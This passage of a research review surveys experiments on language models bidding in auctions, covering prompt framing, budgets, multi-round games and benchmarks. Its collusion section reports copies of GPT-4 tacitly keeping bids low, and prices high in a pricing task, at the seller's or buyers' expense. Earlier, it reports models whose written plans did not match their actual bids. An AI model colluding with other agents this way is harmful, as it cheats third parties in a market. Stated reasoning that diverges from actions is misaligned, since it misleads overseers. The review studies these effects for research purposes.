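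GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly its value under the second-price rule and below its value by nearly the optimal amount under the first-price rule. In the clock auction, it stated the dominant strategy instead of working through the rising prices, so there were no clock bids to measure. It was much less accurate in auctions with common values, where each bidder saw only an estimate of the item's value that could be off by up to 20. In these auctions, all five models, like people, did worse under the first-price rule.

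Unlike the students who gradually learned in clock auctions, GPT-4o did not bid noticeably better after seeing the results of earlier auctions. It did respond to the closing rule in eBay-style auctions. When the auction closed at a fixed time, GPT-4o's copies placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period. When late bids extended the auction, the share fell to 7%. People likewise bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed close, than on early Amazon, which extended its auctions after late bids.

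### Changing how the choice looks

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, asked whether changes that help people also help models. They ran second-price auctions with private values of up to $49 and no budgets, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. In sealed auctions, the models bid below value on average. On a clock that hid rivals' exits, the average gap shrank from $0.50 to $0.10 for Claude, from $1.60 to $1.20 for Gemini, from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o and from $5.30 to $0.30 for Gemma. Li's theory, developed for people, predicts this improvement because staying until the price reaches one's value is obviously dominant on a clock.

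The researchers then kept the sealed-bid format and changed only the prompt. The table shows the average distance between bid and value across the four models.

| Addition to the prompt | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Lays out what happens if the bid wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
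| Asks what rivals are likely to do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Asks what rivals believe about others | $3.16 | $3.87 |
| Asserts that all rational bidders would converge | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The helpful prompts supply a step of the proof or a conclusion. Asking the model to consider the worst case made no detectable difference, and asking it to think about rivals mostly made results worse. The evidence for the top two rows is moderately strong. Both improvements were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but fell slightly short of significance after correcting for all twenty prompts tested.

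Each model also wrote a short plan before bidding, but the plans did not improve along with the bids. After the explanation in the second row, the bids were better, but none of the 600 plans repeated its point. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that mention a worst case from 2% to 43% without improving the bids. A company that chose a prompt by reading the plans would therefore have picked the wrong one.

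The plans help to explain the errors. When a plan named an amount, the model almost always bid that amount or very close to it. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible in a first-price auction. GPT-4o planned to bid below value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions. Its bids averaged between 82% and 88% of value under all three rules, although third-price bidders should bid above their values.

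### Models that know the proof

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report results for four newer, more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of the second-price rule, their bids were off by about 3 cents on average, which left no room for the helpful prompts to improve them. A formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant was the main content of 55% of GPT-5's plans and 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with at most 1.2% for any older model.

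Some of the newer models still bid worse when the wording changed. One prompt kept the same rule but left out the phrase "second-highest bid" and described the payment as a "price to win" that the other bids determine. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their values, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. In 145 plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid two-thirds of its value, as Ada does when she bids 6.67 for a piano worth 10. The older models had also treated second-price auctions as first-price ones, but they followed a rough habit rather than an exact formula.

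### Early tests with many rounds and limited money

Testing whether a model saves money for later requires more than one auction. In *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in a simulation called AucArena. Three bidders competed for ten items in a row in open ascending auctions. Each item could be resold for twice its starting price, but the bidders saw only an estimate of the resale value, which was 10% too high. The winner paid their own last bid, which in an ascending auction is close to the price at which the runner-up quit.

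Each bidder had either $20,000 or $40,000. The ten items were worth $60,000 together, so a bidder with $20,000 could buy only a third of the total at full value. GPT-4 did best among the language models, which also included GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two models from Mistral. When the cheap items came first, GPT-4 held money back for the expensive ones, while the other models spent sooner. GPT-3.5 often dropped out of the bidding with money to spare, and Llama 2 withdrew every time.

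A simple rule beat most of the models in most settings. It raised the price by the minimum each time and stopped after a fixed number of raises, which depended on its budget. The minimum raise was 10% of the starting price and every item was worth twice its starting price, so the rule stopped at roughly the same fraction of value on every item. The best strategy for a bidder with a budget is to multiply every value by the same number, and the rule roughly follows it, which may be why it did well. The researchers scored bidders against one another, so their results do not show how far any bidder was from the best use of its money.

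In *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023), five copies of GPT-4 played townspeople in a drought who submitted sealed bids for water every day for 20 days. They earned between $70 and $120 a day, could save what they didn't spend, and lost health when they went without water. Money mattered only as a means of survival. Water went to the highest bidders first, until too little was left to meet anyone else's needs. Records of people playing the game show that winners paid their own bids, so this was not a second-price auction.

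On one day, the town had 19 units of water and the bids were $150, $200, $120, $180 and $300. The $300 bid came from a player called Eric. He needed 12 units, which left too little for anyone else. He had one health point left and would have died without water, so bidding high was reasonable, but $201 would have been enough. Under a second-price rule, he would have paid $200.

Poorer players fared badly when water was scarce, and the two with the lowest incomes each survived in only one game out of ten. Winning bids rose quickly at first and fell after about day 10. Ten human judges who had also played the game rated GPT-4 and themselves out of 5, based on their impressions rather than on a measure of how well anyone bid. On average, they gave GPT-4 3.9 for long-term planning and themselves 3.4. For adapting to events, they gave GPT-4 3.4 and themselves 3.7.

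*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) adapted the drought into a ten-round Survival Auction Game, again with sealed bids and limited money. One GPT-4 player faced four others. The method under test prompted GPT-4 to predict each rival's bid from that rival's earlier bids, then to bid based on those predictions. Players using it lasted 9.0 rounds on average, compared with 6.5 for players that bid directly. When the rivals also used the method, the average fell to 6.8.

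Predicting rivals' bids helped in this game, but it made models worse at second-price auctions in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The rules probably explain the difference. When winners pay their own bids, a bidder can use a good forecast to avoid bidding more than is needed to win. In a single second-price auction with private values, a forecast isn't useful. With budgets and only a few rivals, forecasts would also matter under the second-price rule.

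### What newer models do with a budget

In *Market-Bench*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) had 20 models run competing shops. In each of six periods, the shops bid for a supplier's stock in first-price auctions for many units at once, then set retail prices and wrote advertising slogans. Each shop began with 22,500, while the whole stock was worth 300,000 at the supplier's minimum prices. If a shop's bids added up to more than it had, it got nothing.

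Profits were very uneven. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 26,104 and OpenAI's o3 made 13,368. Fourteen of the 20 models made less than 3,500, and Qwen3 30B never submitted a valid bid. Model size was a poor predictor of profit, since the small model Phi-4 made almost as much as GPT-4o. A shop's profit also depended on its prices and slogans, so the ranking does not measure bidding skill alone.

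Zheng and colleagues chose the first-price rule because, they argue, the best policy under a second-price rule would simply be truthful bidding. That is true for a single item and a bidder with ample money, but their shops wanted several units and had hard budgets, so they would still have had to work out how far to scale down their bids.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 suggest that language models have trouble managing limited resources, though neither directly measures bidding under a budget. In *Business Arena* (2026), 15 leading models ran simulated businesses with limited starting capital, and 51% of the runs lost money. Only four models kept their starting capital in every trial, and some of the weaker ones left money idle. The best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice as much as the best model did on average. In *SidConArena* (2026), players trade goods and bid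 in sealed auctions using ships, a scarce resource. Models sometimes bought ships for more than they were worth under the game's rules. A bidder with a budget makes a similar mistake when it sets the shadow price of money too high.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) compares models with bandit learners in auctions decided on more than price. The models sometimes bid at cost (which leaves no profit), gave up, or barely revised their bids after the buyer's preferences changed.

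### Losing money after doing the sums

Some errors come at the very end of a model's reasoning. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models a value and a list of possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The winner would pay their own bid. Suppose a win is worth 20 and the choices are 8 with a 40% chance, 12 with a 65% chance and 16 with an 85% chance. The average profits are 4.80, 5.20 and 3.40, so the best bid is 12.

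The models seldom got the arithmetic wrong. More often, they wrote down the profit of the best bid but then chose another bid. Their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the list. With reasoning limited to 768 tokens (word fragments), wrong answers on lists built from eBay prices lost them 7% to 17% of the profit that an exact calculator would have made. Some of this loss came from cutting the reasoning short. When five of the models could use up to 4,096 tokens, they recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over the same model with no reasoning. The "budget" in the paper's title is this token limit, and no choice affected the money available for the next one.

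Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, used a small neural network rather than a language model to set bids, because language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly. The bidders are programs that buy and resell a partly finished task. The highest bidder has a language model do the next step, then sells the result to the next program. The network learns to set each program's bids by trial and error.

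The researchers tried both the first-price and second-price rules, with bidders that maximise profit on each sale and have no spending limit. Under the second-price rule, if the top bids are 10 and 8, the buyer pays 8 but the previous owner receives 10, so the platform has to cover the remaining 2. Vickrey's scheme for monopolists had the same weakness. The researchers therefore concentrated on the first-price rule. If only one program could do a step, it bid as little as possible, and the programs that had done the earlier steps went unpaid. When several similar but not identical programs competed, they could make a profit and still complete the tasks. These experiments do not show whether a model would choose to bid truthfully, because the researchers required truthful bids under the second-price rule.

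### Models that keep bids low

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same first-price setting in which Q-learners had learned to bid low. Two copies of GPT-4, neither with a budget, bid against each other 300 times for an item worth the same to both. After each auction, they learned who had won and the lowest bid that would have won. They kept written notes of plans and insights from one auction to the next. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

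The result depended on one clause in the instructions. Both versions, run 12 times each, told the model to maximise long-run profit and try many strategies. When the instructions added that higher bids win more often, bids were close to full value and each bidder's profit averaged 0.6% of that value. When they added that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the value, and the seller collected about 77% of what the item was worth, whereas competing bidders would have paid close to 100%.

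Q-learners had pushed revenue even lower, but over far more auctions and only when the seller did not announce the lowest bid that would have won. GPT-4 had that information and still bid low under the second set of instructions. This may be because it also had a record of the last 100 auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz had warned that the announcement might not prevent low bids from bidders with a memory.

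Fish and colleagues traced one cause in a related experiment, where copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products. They stopped a run, replaced the model's notes with a warning about price wars, then resumed it. The next prices were substantially higher. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. They did not repeat the auctions with a newer model or try the second-price rule. That rule kept Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners competitive, but bidders that remember earlier rounds could still take turns winning, as Ada's and Ben's shops did.

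### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a language model in a series of sealed second-price auctions with a budget that forces it to bid below value. The single-auction studies use the second-price rule without budgets. The drought games and Market-Bench have budgets, but winners pay their own bids. AucArena comes closest, because its ascending auctions give almost the same prices as second-price ones, but its bidders had to guess the items' values, and its models date from 2023 and early 2024.

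The experiment would be easy to run because the right answer is known for the advertiser with 200 to spend over 100 auctions. Researchers could check whether a model bids 6.32 instead of 10, and whether it adjusts its bid as its balance and the number of remaining auctions change. This test may be harder for capable models than the older ones because they have learned the proof for a single auction so well. Claude Sonnet 5 has already applied a correct proof to the wrong auction.
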